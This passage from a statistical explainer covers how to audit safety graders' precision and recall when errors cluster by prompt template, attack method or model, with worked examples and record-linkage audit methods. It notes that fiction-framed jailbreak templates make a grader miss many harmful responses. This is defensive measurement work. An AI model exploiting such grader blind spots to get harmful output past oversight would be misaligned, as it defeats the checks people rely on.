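None of these results is close to 0.667. The estimated number of misses is correct on average over all possible samples, but someone who runs the audit once will get only one of these results.

If the auditor instead picked 9,800 unflagged responses at random from the whole log, the reviewers would find about 80 misses, usually between 62 and 98, which would put the estimated recall between about 0.62 and 0.72. Choosing whole templates multiplies the variance of the miss count by about 110, even though the ICC is only about 0.22. The 9,800 responses therefore give only about as much information as 90 chosen at random, which would contain less than one miss on average.

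In the most likely case, the auditor gets no warning. The 20 ordinary templates have about one miss each, which looks like independent errors. An auditor who estimated the ICC from them would get a value near zero and report a narrow interval around 0.89. No formula can correct for unsampled templates that resemble nothing in the sample.

Even a complete review of the log leaves recall on new templates uncertain. Suppose fiction-framed templates like these four make up exactly 2% of everything users might write. Another log of 200 templates would then contain between one and eight of them about 96% of the time. The grader's recall on that log would be about 0.82 with one such template and about 0.53 with eight.

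### The ICC depends on the cutoff

When a grader works by comparing a score with a cutoff, the design effect should use the within-template correlation between indicators of whether each response falls above or below the cutoff. For recall, these indicators record whether the grader was right or wrong, because a truly harmful response that falls below the cutoff is a miss. The scores themselves are available for every response without human review, but Noonan shows that using their correlation instead can make the design effect too large or too small.

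The correlation between two items' scores can be zero even when the correlation between their indicators for being above the cutoff is large. In a constructed example, each cluster contains two items. The first item's score, U, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The second item's score is equally likely to be U or 1 − U, so the correlation between the scores is zero. With the cutoff at 0.9, 10% of items lie above it. If the first item is above the cutoff, however, the second has a 50% chance of being above it too, because its score is either the same or below 0.1. The correlation between the indicators is therefore 4/9, and the design effect is 1.44. Using the correlation between scores instead would give a design effect of 1 and miss the 44% increase in variance.

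Noonan also found a weaker version of this in real data. A question-answering model scored 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs, and the ICC of the scores within paragraphs was practically zero (−0.0026). When Noonan split the scores at their 90th percentile, the ICC of the resulting indicators was 0.064.

The effective sample size changes with the cutoff because the indicators do. Noonan took 14,041 sentences from 946 news documents, each sentence scored by a program that finds names in text. He drew whole documents until he had about 1,000 sentences, used them to set a cutoff at a chosen percentile, and checked what share of the full collection fell below it. He repeated this 4,000 times and calculated the effective sample size, which is the number of independent sentences that would have given the same spread of results. It was 217 at the median, 485 at the 90th percentile, and 621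 at the 95th. When he drew single sentences at random instead, the effective size was close to 1,000 at every cutoff, as expected for a random sample from a fixed collection.

The effective size rose from 217 to 621, but it can also fall. It falls in the constructed example because the indicator correlation is zero at the median and 0.44 at the 90th percentile. A larger effective size also doesn't make a rare event easy to measure. The standard error is about 17% of a 5% rate with 621 independent items, compared with about 7% of a 50% rate with only 217.

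Noonan's theorem applies to cutoffs chosen from the sample and holds for large numbers of clusters. For a cutoff fixed in advance, the indicator version is Kish's formula, as Noonan acknowledges. In an audit, therefore, an ICC measured at one cutoff may not hold at another. If all the harmful responses to some template score between 0.45 and 0.49, a grader with a cutoff of 0.5 misses every one, and lowering the cutoff to 0.4 removes the whole cluster of errors.

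### Estimating the ICC from a pilot

An auditor can use a small pilot to estimate the ICC needed to plan an audit. Suppose reviewers read ten flagged responses from each of ten templates and find 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 5 and 3 harmful ones. The overall precision is 0.80. The sample variance of the ten counts is 5.78, but it would be about 10 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 1.6 if the responses were independent. The ratio of the two variances, 3.6, estimates the design effect. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* converts a design effect into an ICC with the formula (design effect − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of responses per template. Here m is 10, so the ICC is 0.29.

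The more common method comes from the analysis of variance. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* gives it as

ρ = (B − W) / [B + (m − 1)W]

where B is the mean square between clusters and W is the mean square within them. The estimates tend to be slightly too low. In this pilot B is 0.578 and W is 0.120, so the ICC comes to 0.28. The two methods can disagree more when clusters differ in size and in how alike their items are. On the news documents at the 95th percentile, the analysis of variance gave 0.050 and a method based on cluster counts gave 0.027. Noonan's direct measurement agreed better with the counts.

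Either way, an ICC estimated from ten templates is very rough. Leaving out the template that had only three harmful responses lowers the estimate from 0.29 to 0.16. The jackknife, which leaves out each template in turn and measures how much the estimate changes, gives a standard error of about 0.16. The pilot is therefore compatible with any ICC from 0 (no clustering) to about 0.6, which means a design effect between 1 and 6.4 for an audit with ten responses per template. Reading more responses from the same ten templates would help only a little. Medical researchers have the same difficulty. According to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, the average external pilot for a cluster randomised trial has just eight clusters.

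The auditor should also estimate the ICC separately for each error rate, because a single pooled figure can mislead. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), two models appeared to have much more strongly correlated judgments than the others when the calculation mixed correct and incorrect answers, but the difference disappeared when the two groups were treated separately. In a grader audit, the ICC for precision comes from flagged responses only, and the ICC for misses comes from unflagged ones. If a small pilot of unflagged responses contains no misses, as may happen, the ICC for misses can't be calculated.

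Planning with several values of the ICC is therefore safer than planning with one estimate, as is choosing a design that hardly depends on the ICC. With two responses per template, the design effect can't exceed 2, whatever the ICC is.

### More templates or more responses per template

With k templates and m responses from each, the effective sample size is km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. As m grows, this approaches k/ρ and goes no higher. Forty templates with an ICC of 0.3 can never be worth more than 133 independent responses, even if reviewers read thousands from each. Spreading the same 400 reviews over more templates helps a great deal:

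| Templates | Responses from each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 108 |
| 80 | 5 | 182 |
| 200 | 2 | 308 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 |

Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, calculated how many community health workers to visit, and how many households to check per worker, in an audit of household records in Rwanda. The audit had to distinguish areas where at least 25% of records were wrong from areas where at most 5% were, with at most a 10% risk of error either way. If records were independent, 20 would be enough. With an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the auditors could check one household for each of 20 workers, 6 for each of 5 workers, or 68 for each of 2 workers. With a ρ of 0.2, two or three workers would be too few, however many households were checked. In general, if an audit would require n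 independent items, it must sample at least ρ × n clusters when errors cluster.

In Rwanda, adding another worker to the sample could mean travelling to another village. When Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues assumed $500 per worker and $10 per household, the cheapest plan at an ICC of 0.1 was 3 workers with 15 households each, for $1,950. Sampling 20 workers with one household each would have cost $10,200.

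An auditor can calculate the best compromise directly. If each new template costs C and each response costs c, the total cost is k(C + cm). The variance is proportional to [1 + (m − 1)ρ]/km. Multiplying the two removes k, and the product is smallest when

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Reviewers may need time to understand an unfamiliar template before they can label its responses. If that takes as long as labelling five responses, the best number of responses to label per template is about 3 at an ICC of 0.3 and about 10 at an ICC of 0.05. If an unfamiliar template takes no extra time, one response per template is best, although the auditor needs at least two from some templates to estimate the ICC.

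These calculations treat the template as the cluster, which is right if the result has to hold for new templates of the same general kind. If it has to hold for new attack methods, the cluster is the attack method, and there are usually far fewer of those. Yang and colleagues' benchmark has 35,508 responses but only 21 transformations. If the ICC for transformations were 0.3, the whole benchmark would provide no more evidence about the next transformation someone invents than 70 independent responses would. Even that assumes the 21 can be treated as a random sample of the transformations people might use.

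## How are confidence intervals for precision and recall computed when errors cluster?

The design effect is useful for planning an audit. Once reviewers have labelled the sample, an auditor can compute the standard error from how much the clusters differ, without estimating an ICC first.

Precision and recall are ratios whose numerators and denominators can both vary from sample to sample. An auditor who picks templates at random doesn't know beforehand how many flagged responses they contain, which is the denominator of precision. The denominator of recall, the number of harmful responses, becomes known only after the review. The numerator and denominator also tend to rise and fall together. A sample with several heavily flagged templates has more flags and more harmful flags, and much of that variation cancels in the ratio. The standard error therefore has to account for the variation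 in both quantities and the correlation between them.

### A worked example with six templates

Suppose template j contributes mⱼ flagged responses to the review, of which xⱼ are harmful. The estimated precision p̂ is Σxⱼ / Σmⱼ. Each template has a residual,

dⱼ = xⱼ − p̂mⱼ

which is the number of harmful responses above or below what the overall precision predicts. Linearisation replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation, in which the error of p̂ is a sum of such residuals divided by the total number of responses. With k templates, this gives

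Var(p̂) ≈ [k / (k − 1)] × Σdⱼ² / (Σmⱼ)²

Suppose six templates have ten flagged responses each, of which 10, 10, 10, 9, 7 and 2 are harmful. Precision is 48/60, or 0.80, so the expected number of harmful responses per template is eight. The residuals are 2, 2, 2, 1, −1 and −6, and their squares add up to 50. The variance of the precision estimate is 6/5 × 50/3,600, or 0.0167, and its standard error is 0.129. Treating the 60 responses as independent would give a standard error of 0.052. The ratio of the two variances is 6.25, so the 60 responses estimate precision about as accurately as 9.6 independent ones would.

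The standard error is a rough estimate, because the last template contributes 36 of the 50 in the sum. Without that template, precision would be 0.92 and the standard error 0.058. Student's t distribution allows for such imprecision by using a larger multiplier than the usual 1.96. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, here the number of templates minus one. With five degrees of freedom, it is 2.57, and the interval runs from 0.47 to 1.13.

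Precision can't exceed 1, but this interval reaches 1.13, and it would still reach 1.05 with the multiplier of 1.96. Cutting it off at 1 would remove the impossible values but leave the wrong shape, because an estimate of a high rate can fall much further below the true rate than above it.

### Intervals that stay between 0 and 1

The same problem occurs with independent items when samples are small or rates are extreme. Anglin compared several intervals by drawing many samples with a known true rate and measuring how often each interval contained that rate, which is called the interval's coverage. A 95% interval should have coverage of about 95%.

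The textbook Wald interval is p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors. When the true rate was 0.95, it covered the truth only 66% of the time with 20 items and 40% of the time with ten. A sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing no errors, in which case the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 100%. The percentile bootstrap resamples the data many times and takes the middle 95% of the results. It failed in the same way, with coverage of 66% and 38%, because resampling ten correct labels can never produce a wrong one.

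Three other intervals did much better in Anglin's simulations:

- The Wilson interval contains every rate that is statistically compatible with the observed count, using the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. Its worst coverage was 89%.
- The Agresti-Coull interval adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. Coverage never fell below 92.5%.
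- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage for independent items, at the price of being somewhat wider.

Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling also fixed the bootstrap. The fix matters for F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because the three formulas above apply only to simple proportions. With 10% of texts in the class of interest and samples of 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage for F1, while the fixed version was almost always at 95%.

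The sample size in all these formulas is the number of items in the metric's denominator. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall of 0.70 to within 0.05 with an Agresti-Coull interval requires 320 harmful items. In the example log, 2.4% of responses are harmful, so a simple random sample would have to contain about 13,300 responses to include that many.

### Why the effective sample size is not enough

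For clustered data, an auditor can replace the number of items in these formulas with the effective sample size, which is p̂(1 − p̂) divided by the clustered variance. In the six-template example, this is 9.6. The auditor estimates that variance from only six templates, however, rather than knowing it exactly. To account for this, the auditor can multiply the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding multiplier from Student's t distribution. With five degrees of freedom, this reduces the effective sample size from 9.6 to 5.6.

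Korn and Graubard, two survey statisticians, proposed both adjustments in 1998. Using the adjusted size in the Clopper-Pearson formula gives what survey analysts call a Korn-Graubard interval. (The formula accepts fractional counts.) For the six templates, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|
| Wald, 60 independent responses | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Clustered standard error, multiplier 1.96 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
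| Clustered standard error, multiplier 2.57 | 0.47 to 1.13 |
| Percentile bootstrap of whole templates | 0.55 to 0.98 |
| Wilson, effective size 9.6 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| Wilson, effective size 5.6 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| Korn-Graubard, effective size 5.6 | 0.31 to 0.99 |

The bootstrap interval is probably too narrow because it treats the six sampled templates as the only ones that could occur.

Anglin tested the adjustments on simulated texts by 2,000 people. The classifier's success rate averaged 0.90 and varied from person to person, with an ICC of about 0.1. With samples of 5 to 50 people and about 30 texts each, the unadjusted Agresti-Coull interval contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, adjusting for effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and also adjusting for degrees of freedom raised it to 94.7%. Resampling whole people gave 91.7% coverage, even with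 the imaginary observations added. A hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples people and then texts within each person, also reached 94.7%. With only about three texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap gave wider intervals than necessary, and resampling whole people was enough.

When Anglin instead drew texts at random from the whole collection, the unadjusted intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. This agrees with the earlier result that clustering doesn't matter for a random sample from a fixed log.

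These simulations are good evidence for the double adjustment when error rates vary smoothly between clusters. They don't include anything like the fiction templates in the example log, where a few clusters contain most of the errors.

### Recall from two separate samples

Many audits review one random sample of flagged responses and another of unflagged ones. Recall then depends on the two estimated shares of harmful responses, p among the F flagged and q among the U unflagged. It is easiest to work with the odds, because they are a simple quotient:

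recall / (1 − recall) = Fp / (Uq)

If the two samples are independent, the relative standard error of these odds is approximately

s = √[Var(p)/p² + Var(q)/q²]

Multiplying and dividing the odds by exp(1.96s), then converting back to recall, gives an interval that cannot leave the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the auditor of the example log estimates a precision of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.02, and finds four misses in 500 random unflagged responses. The relative standard error is 2.5% for the precision p and about 50% for the miss rate q among unflagged responses. The estimated recall is 0.67, with a confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.84, and nearly all of the interval's width comes from estimating q from only four misses.

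The variances of p and q can be calculated in a way that accounts for clustering. But if both samples come from the same randomly chosen templates, the two estimates are no longer independent, and the auditor also has to account for their covariance.

### One method for any metric

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give a method that covers precision, recall, F1 and any other metric that is a smooth function of the four cells of the table of labels against truth. It works as follows:

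1. For each item, record a 1 in the cell it belongs to and a 0 in the other three.
2. Average over all N items to get the share of items in each cell.
3. For each cluster, subtract the cell counts that these overall shares predict for a cluster of its size.
4. Multiply the four residuals of each cluster with one another, add up the products over clusters, and divide by N. The result is a matrix, Ω, of variances and covariances.
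5. Work out how much the metric changes when each cell share changes slightly. These four slopes form the gradient g, and the standard error is √(gᵀΩg / N).

Statisticians call this a sandwich variance because the matrix of residuals sits between two copies of another term. For precision, the calculation reduces to the one using the residuals dⱼ in the six-template example. For recall, a template's residual is the number of its harmful responses that the grader caught minus the overall recall times its total number of harmful responses. Hong and colleagues leave out the factor k/(k − 1) and use 1.96 as the multiplier, so on the six templates their method gives a standard error of 0.118 and an interval from 0.57 to 1.03.

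The method lets items within a cluster depend on each other in any way, but it needs many independent clusters, none of them large enough to dominate. The true rates must not be 0 or 1. The method also assumes that every cluster has the same expected cell shares. This is reasonable if the templates are a random sample, even though their error rates differ, because before the draw any of them could be an easy or a hard one. But the assumption also requires that a template's size be unrelated to its error rate, and Noonan's data on partial solutions showed that this can fail.

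### How well the method covers

Hong and colleagues simulated clusters of 100 to 300 items. The table shows their hardest setting, in which every pair of items in a cluster has a correlation of 0.8 on an underlying scale. The naive interval treats items as independent.

| Metric and share of positive items | Clusters | Cluster-robust coverage | Naive coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of 0.70, 50% positive | 200 | 94.3% | 20.3% |
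| Recall of 0.70, 50% positive | 25 | 92.8% | 20.0% |
| Recall of 0.80, 20% positive | 25 | 87.4% | 33.1% |
| Precision of 0.67, 20% positive | 25 | 84.8% | 28.1% |
| F1 of 0.14, 1% positive | 200 | 80.2% | 18.5% |
| F1 of 0.14, 1% positive | 25 | 41.1% | 14.1% |

Adding clusters does not help the naive interval, which contains the true value about 20% of the time in the first setting with either 25 or 200 clusters. When the correlation was weaker and faded with distance between items, the naive interval's coverage was much better, sometimes as good as the robust interval's. Every simulated dataset was clustered, so the study doesn't show how much wider the robust interval would be than the naive one if errors were independent.

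The last two rows matter most for safety audits, because harmful items are usually rare. Even with 200 clusters of about 200 items each, the robust interval for F1 missed the true value in one sample out of five. A sample that size has about 40,000 labelled items, more than most auditors can afford.

The earlier example of reading 20 whole templates from the log shows how this happens. If the sample has no fiction templates, the interval is narrow and lies above the true recall of 0.667. If it has one, the linearised interval with 19 degrees of freedom runs from about −0.01 to 0.97, which contains the true recall but is too wide to be useful. If it has two, the upper limit is typically about 0.64, below the true recall. So a nominal 95% interval covers the true recall in only about 30% of audits, even though the auditor has clustered by the right variable.

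### Testing a grader against a target

Ignoring clusters can also change a decision. Hong and colleagues tested a program that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensors, using data from 25 people. They estimated its F1, averaged over activities, at 0.774 and tested whether it was above a target of 0.755. The program passed when they treated every measurement as independent, with a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001. When they clustered the measurements by person, the standard error rose to 0.020 and the p-value to 0.18, so the program no longer passed. They chose the target to suit the small dataset, but a release rule such as "precision must exceed 0.75" could be affected in the same way.

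To plan such a test, they give the number of items needed as

N ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² V / (expected rate − target)²

where V is the variance per item, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the error risks the auditor accepts. Suppose the auditor wants a 90% chance of showing that precision exceeds 0.75 when it is really 0.80, with a 5% risk of passing a grader that is exactly at 0.75. With independent errors, V is 0.16 and the audit needs about 550 flagged responses. The six templates imply a V of 1.0, which raises this to about 3,400 responses from 340 templates.

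When Hong and colleagues tested the formula in simulation with a planned 80% chance of success, 80.2% of runs succeeded. But they estimated V from a simulated pilot of 2,000 clusters, while the pilot in their smartphone example had only three people. An estimate of V from so few clusters could be wrong by a large factor.

### A small probe of missed cases

Audits of missed cases often have very few clusters. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations for users who insult, threaten or coerce an AI model. They used a list of word patterns and the moderation labels that came with the data. To check for misses, one author read 29 user messages that neither the patterns nor the labels had flagged, and found mistreatment in four (13.8%, with a Wilson interval from 5.5% to 30.6%).

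Zeng and colleagues call this interval nominal because the 29 messages were not a simple random sample. They all came from three blocks of rows in the dataset's first file. If the intraclass correlation within blocks were 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 16. Adjusting for two degrees of freedom, with a multiplier of 4.30, would cut this to about three, and the Wilson interval would run from 1% to 66%.

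After correcting for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues estimate that detected mistreatment makes up 0.90% of messages. A miss rate of 13.8% among unflagged messages would then mean a recall of roughly 6%. Recall could be at most about 15% under the nominal interval, but it could be above 40% under the wider one. These values are rough because the 0.90% and 13.8% figures don't use exactly the same definitions. Recall still seems likely to be below one half, but the probe doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

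In the same data, 37.4% of the messages that the patterns flagged were exact copies of an earlier one, which is a very strong form of clustering. The 6,403 flags for jailbreak attempts covered only 2,199 distinct texts. A grader that sees only the text and always gives identical texts the same answer is right on every copy or wrong on every copy, so grading a second copy adds no information. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that these duplicates make their prevalence intervals too narrow. An auditor can at least group exact duplicates before starting the review.

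### When the review finds no errors

If a sample contains no errors, every residual is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero and the ICC cannot be estimated. For n independent items, the rule of three is the usual way to set an upper bound on the error rate. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An auditor who finds no misses in 500 random, independent unflagged responses can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate among unflagged responses is below 0.6%. In the example log, that would mean at most 588 misses and a recall of at least 0.73.

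The true miss rate among unflagged responses in that log is 0.82%, so the bound would be wrong. This is rare with a random sample of 500, but much more common if the auditor reads 25 unflagged responses from each of 20 random templates. Most such samples contain no fiction template, and the ordinary templates have few misses, so about 23% of these audits would find no misses and report a bound that is too low.

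Dividing by the effective sample size gives a more cautious bound of 3 × (design effect)/n, but the auditor has to assume an ICC. With an ICC of 0.22, roughly the value for misses in the example log, the design effect is 6.3, the bound rises from 0.6% to 3.8%, and the guaranteed recall falls from 0.73 to 0.30. If the responses within each template were either all errors or all correct, the 500 responses would count as 20, and the bound would be about 14%.

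An auditor can also bound the share of templates that would fail a review without knowing the ICC. If 20 randomly chosen templates all pass a review of 25 responses each, then with 95% confidence fewer than 14% of all templates would fail that review. This is less informative than a bound on the miss rate, but it is correct however the errors cluster. By the same reasoning, an auditor needs about 150 templates to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a hidden type that makes up 2% of a large population of templates.

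### Several clusterings at once

A response can share its template with some responses, its attack method with others and its answering model with still others. If each template belongs to only one attack method, the template clusters are nested within the attack-method clusters, and analysts can cluster by attack method. Hong and colleagues' method then remains valid, because it allows any dependence within a cluster as long as the clusters are independent of each other.

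When the groupings cross, their method doesn't apply directly, and they refer readers to one that Cameron, Gelbach and Miller published in 2011. It computes the clustered variance three times:

Var = Var(by template) + Var(by attack) − Var(by template-attack pair)

The first term covers errors that responses share because they have the same template, and the second covers errors they share because of the same attack. Responses with the same template and attack are counted in both terms, so the third term removes the double count.

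In the example with six templates and 12 false alarms, suppose one attack method produced 20 of the 60 responses, including all 12 false alarms. Eight of those 20 responses are in the worst template and six are in each of the next two. A second attack produced the remaining responses in those three templates and all the responses in a fourth, and a third attack produced those in the last two. The squared residuals add up to 50 by template, 96 by attack and 57.7 by template-attack pair. The combined variance is (50 + 96 − 57.7)/3,600, so the standard error is 0.157, compared with 0.118 for templates alone (both without the small-sample factor). With only three attacks, there are two degrees of freedom and the half-width would be 0.67, so the interval would give almost no information about precision under a new attack.

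An auditor doesn't always need to cluster by every possible grouping. For example, clustering by answering model is necessary only when the conclusion has to hold for models beyond those audited. If a company only needs results for the four models it runs, reporting precision for each is more useful than reporting a wider interval for their average.

Graders can also cluster. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 language-model judges from six providers give the same verdict when someone rewords their instructions. Models from one company share training data and methods, so a weakness in one may reappear in the others. An earlier version of the paper counted these models as separate evidence, which led to a claim that the researchers later retracted. The new version clusters the judges by the company that trained them, and two of the four claims no longer hold.

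Clustering by company is right for a claim about judges in general, though it leaves few clusters. The same data can also be grouped by instruction wording. The benchmark has 880 items, but each of its four tasks uses only five versions of the instructions, so any conclusion about how judges react to new wordings rests on five versions per task.

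## How do record-matching audits estimate precision and recall from clerical review?

An auditor who draws one random sample of flagged items and another of unflagged ones has split the log into two groups. Statisticians who audit record linkage usually use many more, because most rejected pairs are obvious non-matches and a few are borderline. They sort the pairs into bands by match weight, have clerks review a random sample from each band, and scale each sample's results up to the size of its band. They have to sample bands below the cutoff too, since all the missed matches are there.

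Linkage staff have often set cutoffs by spot-checking pairs. *Sampling-Based Clerical Review Methods in Probabilistic Linking* (2011), an Australian Bureau of Statistics paper, proposed random sampling as a sounder way to set them. Later work also uses such samples to measure errors.

### Bands of match weight

Suppose band b contains N_b pairs. Clerks review n_b of them, picked at random, and find that a share p_b are true matches. The band then contains an estimated N_b × p_b matches, and adding up the bands gives

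precision = Σ N_b p_b over linked bands / Σ N_b over linked bands

recall = Σ N_b p_b over linked bands / Σ N_b p_b over all bands

Here is an invented linkage with four bands and a cutoff at 20:

| Match weight | Decision | Pairs | Reviewed | Matches found | Estimated matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | linked | 40,000 | 100 | 100 | 40,000 |
| 20 to 30 | linked | 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,000 |
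| 10 to 20 | rejected | 20,000 | 100 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Below 10 | rejected | 400,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Precision is 49,000/50,000, or 0.98, and recall is 49,000/51,000, or 0.96. Counting the reviewed links without scaling them up would give a precision of 190/200, or 0.95, which is too low because the clerks reviewed the second band, which contains all the false links, at four times the rate of the first.

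The variance of a band's estimated number of matches is

Var(N_b p_b) = N_b² × (1 − n_b/N_b) × p_b(1 − p_b) / (n_b − 1)

The clerks sample each band separately, so the variances add. In the example, the standard deviation is about 300 matches for the second band and 600 for the third. Precision therefore has a standard error of 300/50,000, or 0.6 percentage points. The odds formula for recall from two separate samples also works here and gives an interval from 0.93 to 0.98.

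One person can have many records, so errors in pairs involving the same person tend to cluster. The variance formula is still valid, for the same reason that clustering doesn't matter in a random sample from a fixed log.

Boyd, Guiver and colleagues (2016), in *A simple sampling method for estimating the accuracy of large scale record linkage projects*, tested the procedure on a synthetic file, so they knew which records belonged to the same person. The file contained 495,369 records for 47,337 imaginary people, with the kinds of error found in real administrative files. They sorted the record pairs into 31 bands by the whole-number part of the match weight, and seven people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs from each band. The researchers report that the estimated precision and recall were relatively close to the true values and varied little between reviewers, although the reviewers agreed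 only moderately on individual pairs.

This was a favourable test for weight bands. The generator put errors into separate fields, such as surname or date of birth, and each error lowers the match weight of a true pair. Most missed matches should therefore lie not far below the cutoff, where the bands are fairly small and 100 reviews can estimate the number of missed matches fairly well.

### The lowest band and the pairs outside every band

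In the invented linkage, the lowest band contains 85% of the pairs but contributes nothing to the estimate of missed matches or to its variance. In a real audit, much can depend on such a band. *Mesurer la qualité d'un couplage probabiliste par des vérifications manuelles* (Dasylva, Abeysundera and colleagues, 2016) describes an audit of Statistics Canada's linkage of 2.3 million health survey records to 3.6 million death records. Three people independently reviewed 125 pairs from each of eight weight bands. The estimated precision was 98.64%, and an estimated 2.43% of matches were missed, for a recall of 97.57%.

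The reviewers must have found no missed matches in the two lowest bands, because even one would have pushed the estimate of missed matches far above 855. Each reviewed pair represents 7,044 pairs in the lowest band and 2,222 in the next. One missed match in the lowest band would have cut the estimated recall from 98% to 81%. By the rule of three, finding none in that band's 125 reviews is still compatible with a match rate of up to 2.4%. That rate would mean about 21,000 missed matches among the band's 880,515 pairs, and a recall of 61%.

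Recall is probably much higher than that, but the evidence for this comes from the match weights rather than the review. If the weights are right, a pair at the top of the lowest band has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being a match, and the whole band should contain fewer than 400 matches. Dasylva and colleagues warn that weights can be quite inaccurate when staff have adjusted them by hand.

Even this lowest band leaves out most of the pairs. The two files form about 8.3 trillion pairs, far too many to compare. Linkage programs therefore begin with blocking, which limits comparisons to records that agree on some rough feature. Boyd and colleagues' program compared two records if they had the same first initial and similar-sounding surnames, or if they had the same date of birth. If a woman changes her surname and a clerk mistypes her date of birth in one file, her two records meet neither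 condition. The program never compares them, so the pair has no match weight and isn't in any band.

At Statistics Canada, blocking reduced the 8.3 trillion pairs to 418 million. The auditors then left out every pair with a weight below 1, leaving 1.2 million. Their recall figure therefore covers only the matches among those 1.2 million pairs. Recall over all matches equals that figure multiplied by the share of matches that survive both cuts. If the cuts lost 5% of matches, a recall of 0.976 would fall to 0.927.

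Sampling can't realistically measure this loss. If 1,000 matches lay outside the blocks, about one discarded pair in eight billion would be a match. *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage* (Dasylva and Goussanou, 2022) instead proposes a statistical model that requires no clerical review. The model applies when one of the sources covers the whole population and neither contains duplicates.

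### Neyman allocation

Boyd and colleagues reviewed the same number of pairs in every band, as did the Statistics Canada team. Equal numbers are simple, but usually there is a better way to divide the work. With n_h reviews in group h, the variance of the estimated total is roughly the sum of N_h²S_h²/n_h, where N_h is the size of the group and S_h is the standard deviation of a single item. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate q, S is √[q(1 − q)]. One more review in group h reduces the variance by about N_h²S_h²/n_h². If that reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving a review to the first group improves the estimate. No further improvement is possible once the reductions are equal, which happens when

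n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_h S_h

This is Neyman allocation, which assigns more reviews to large groups and to groups where the outcome is hard to predict.

Take the 98,000 unflagged responses in the example log, and suppose the auditor can tell which ones have a fictional framing. The 2,000 fiction responses have a miss rate of 30%, so S is 0.458 and N × S is 917. The other 96,000 responses contain 200 misses, so their rate is 0.21%, S is 0.0456, and N × S is 4,377. With 500 reviews in total, the fiction responses should get 500 × 917/5,294, or about 87, and the rest should get 413. The table shows how far the estimated number of misses would typically be from the true 800:

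| How the auditor divides 500 reviews | Fiction | Other | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 10 | about 490 | 394 misses |
| In proportion to group size | 10 | 490 | 351 misses |
| Equally | 250 | 250 | 283 misses |
| Neyman allocation | 87 | 413 | 237 misses |

A simple random sample would need about 1,390 reviews to do as well as Neyman allocation does with 500.

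The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the ordinary responses. Reviewers check 413 of them and find 0.86 misses on average, each of which adds 232 to the estimated total. In about 42% of audits they find none, so the estimate is around 600 misses and recall comes out at about 0.73 instead of 0.67. Splitting the log by fiction framing helps a lot in estimating the misses inside the fiction templates, but it doesn't make the scattered misses among ordinary responses easier to find.

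The best allocation also depends on whether the auditor is estimating precision or recall. An audit of precision needs only flagged responses. The error in a recall estimate depends on the relative errors of the caught and missed totals, so the auditor should divide each group's N × S by the total it contributes to. This gives 800/1,600, or 0.5, for the flagged responses and 5,294/800, or 6.6, for the unflagged ones. Only about 7% of the reviews should therefore go to flagged responses, although they include two thirds of the harmful material.

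### Planning with unknown error rates

Neyman allocation requires the error rate in each group, which the audit is meant to estimate. One way around this is to learn from earlier audits. Smith and colleagues searched their census data for features that predict false links and missed matches. False links depended mainly on which stage of the program made the link and on how hard the area was to count. The best predictors of missed matches were the match probability, age and sex. Error rates were highest for people whose age or sex was missing from the census record and, among those with a recorded age, for people over 65. Sorting pairs by such features should give groups with clearly different error rates.

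If the assumed error rates are wrong, Neyman allocation can be worse than sampling in proportion to group size. Smith and colleagues give an example with nine groups and assumed error rates from 0.5% to 40%. If every group's true rate is 10%, Neyman allocation gives a variance about 35% higher than proportional sampling, because the auditor does too few reviews in the groups assumed to have low error rates.

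Smith and colleagues also tried inverse sampling, which doesn't rely on assumed rates. Clerks review randomly ordered pairs until they have found a fixed number of errors. About 100 errors give a standard error of roughly 10% of the rate, however rare the errors are, but nobody knows beforehand how many reviews this will take. Applying inverse sampling within groups, which they hoped would save work, took 1,905 reviews on average in a small test with three groups, compared with 1,884 without groups. Neyman allocation with the correct rates would have needed only about 1,120.

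They suggested using a first round of sampling to estimate rough rates for a Neyman allocation, but left this for further research. Thomson and Wray (2026), in *Pilot Samples for Estimation of Linkage Error*, tested the idea in simulations. They recommend a pilot of about 30 pairs per group, because larger pilots reduced the uncertainty very little. For the same total number of reviews, Neyman allocation based on pilots gave a margin of error of 0.85 percentage points, compared with 0.93 for proportional allocation. Proportional allocation would need about 20% more reviews to reach the smaller margin. The gain would be bigger on the example log, where proportional allocation would need more than twice as many reviews as an ideal Neyman allocation.

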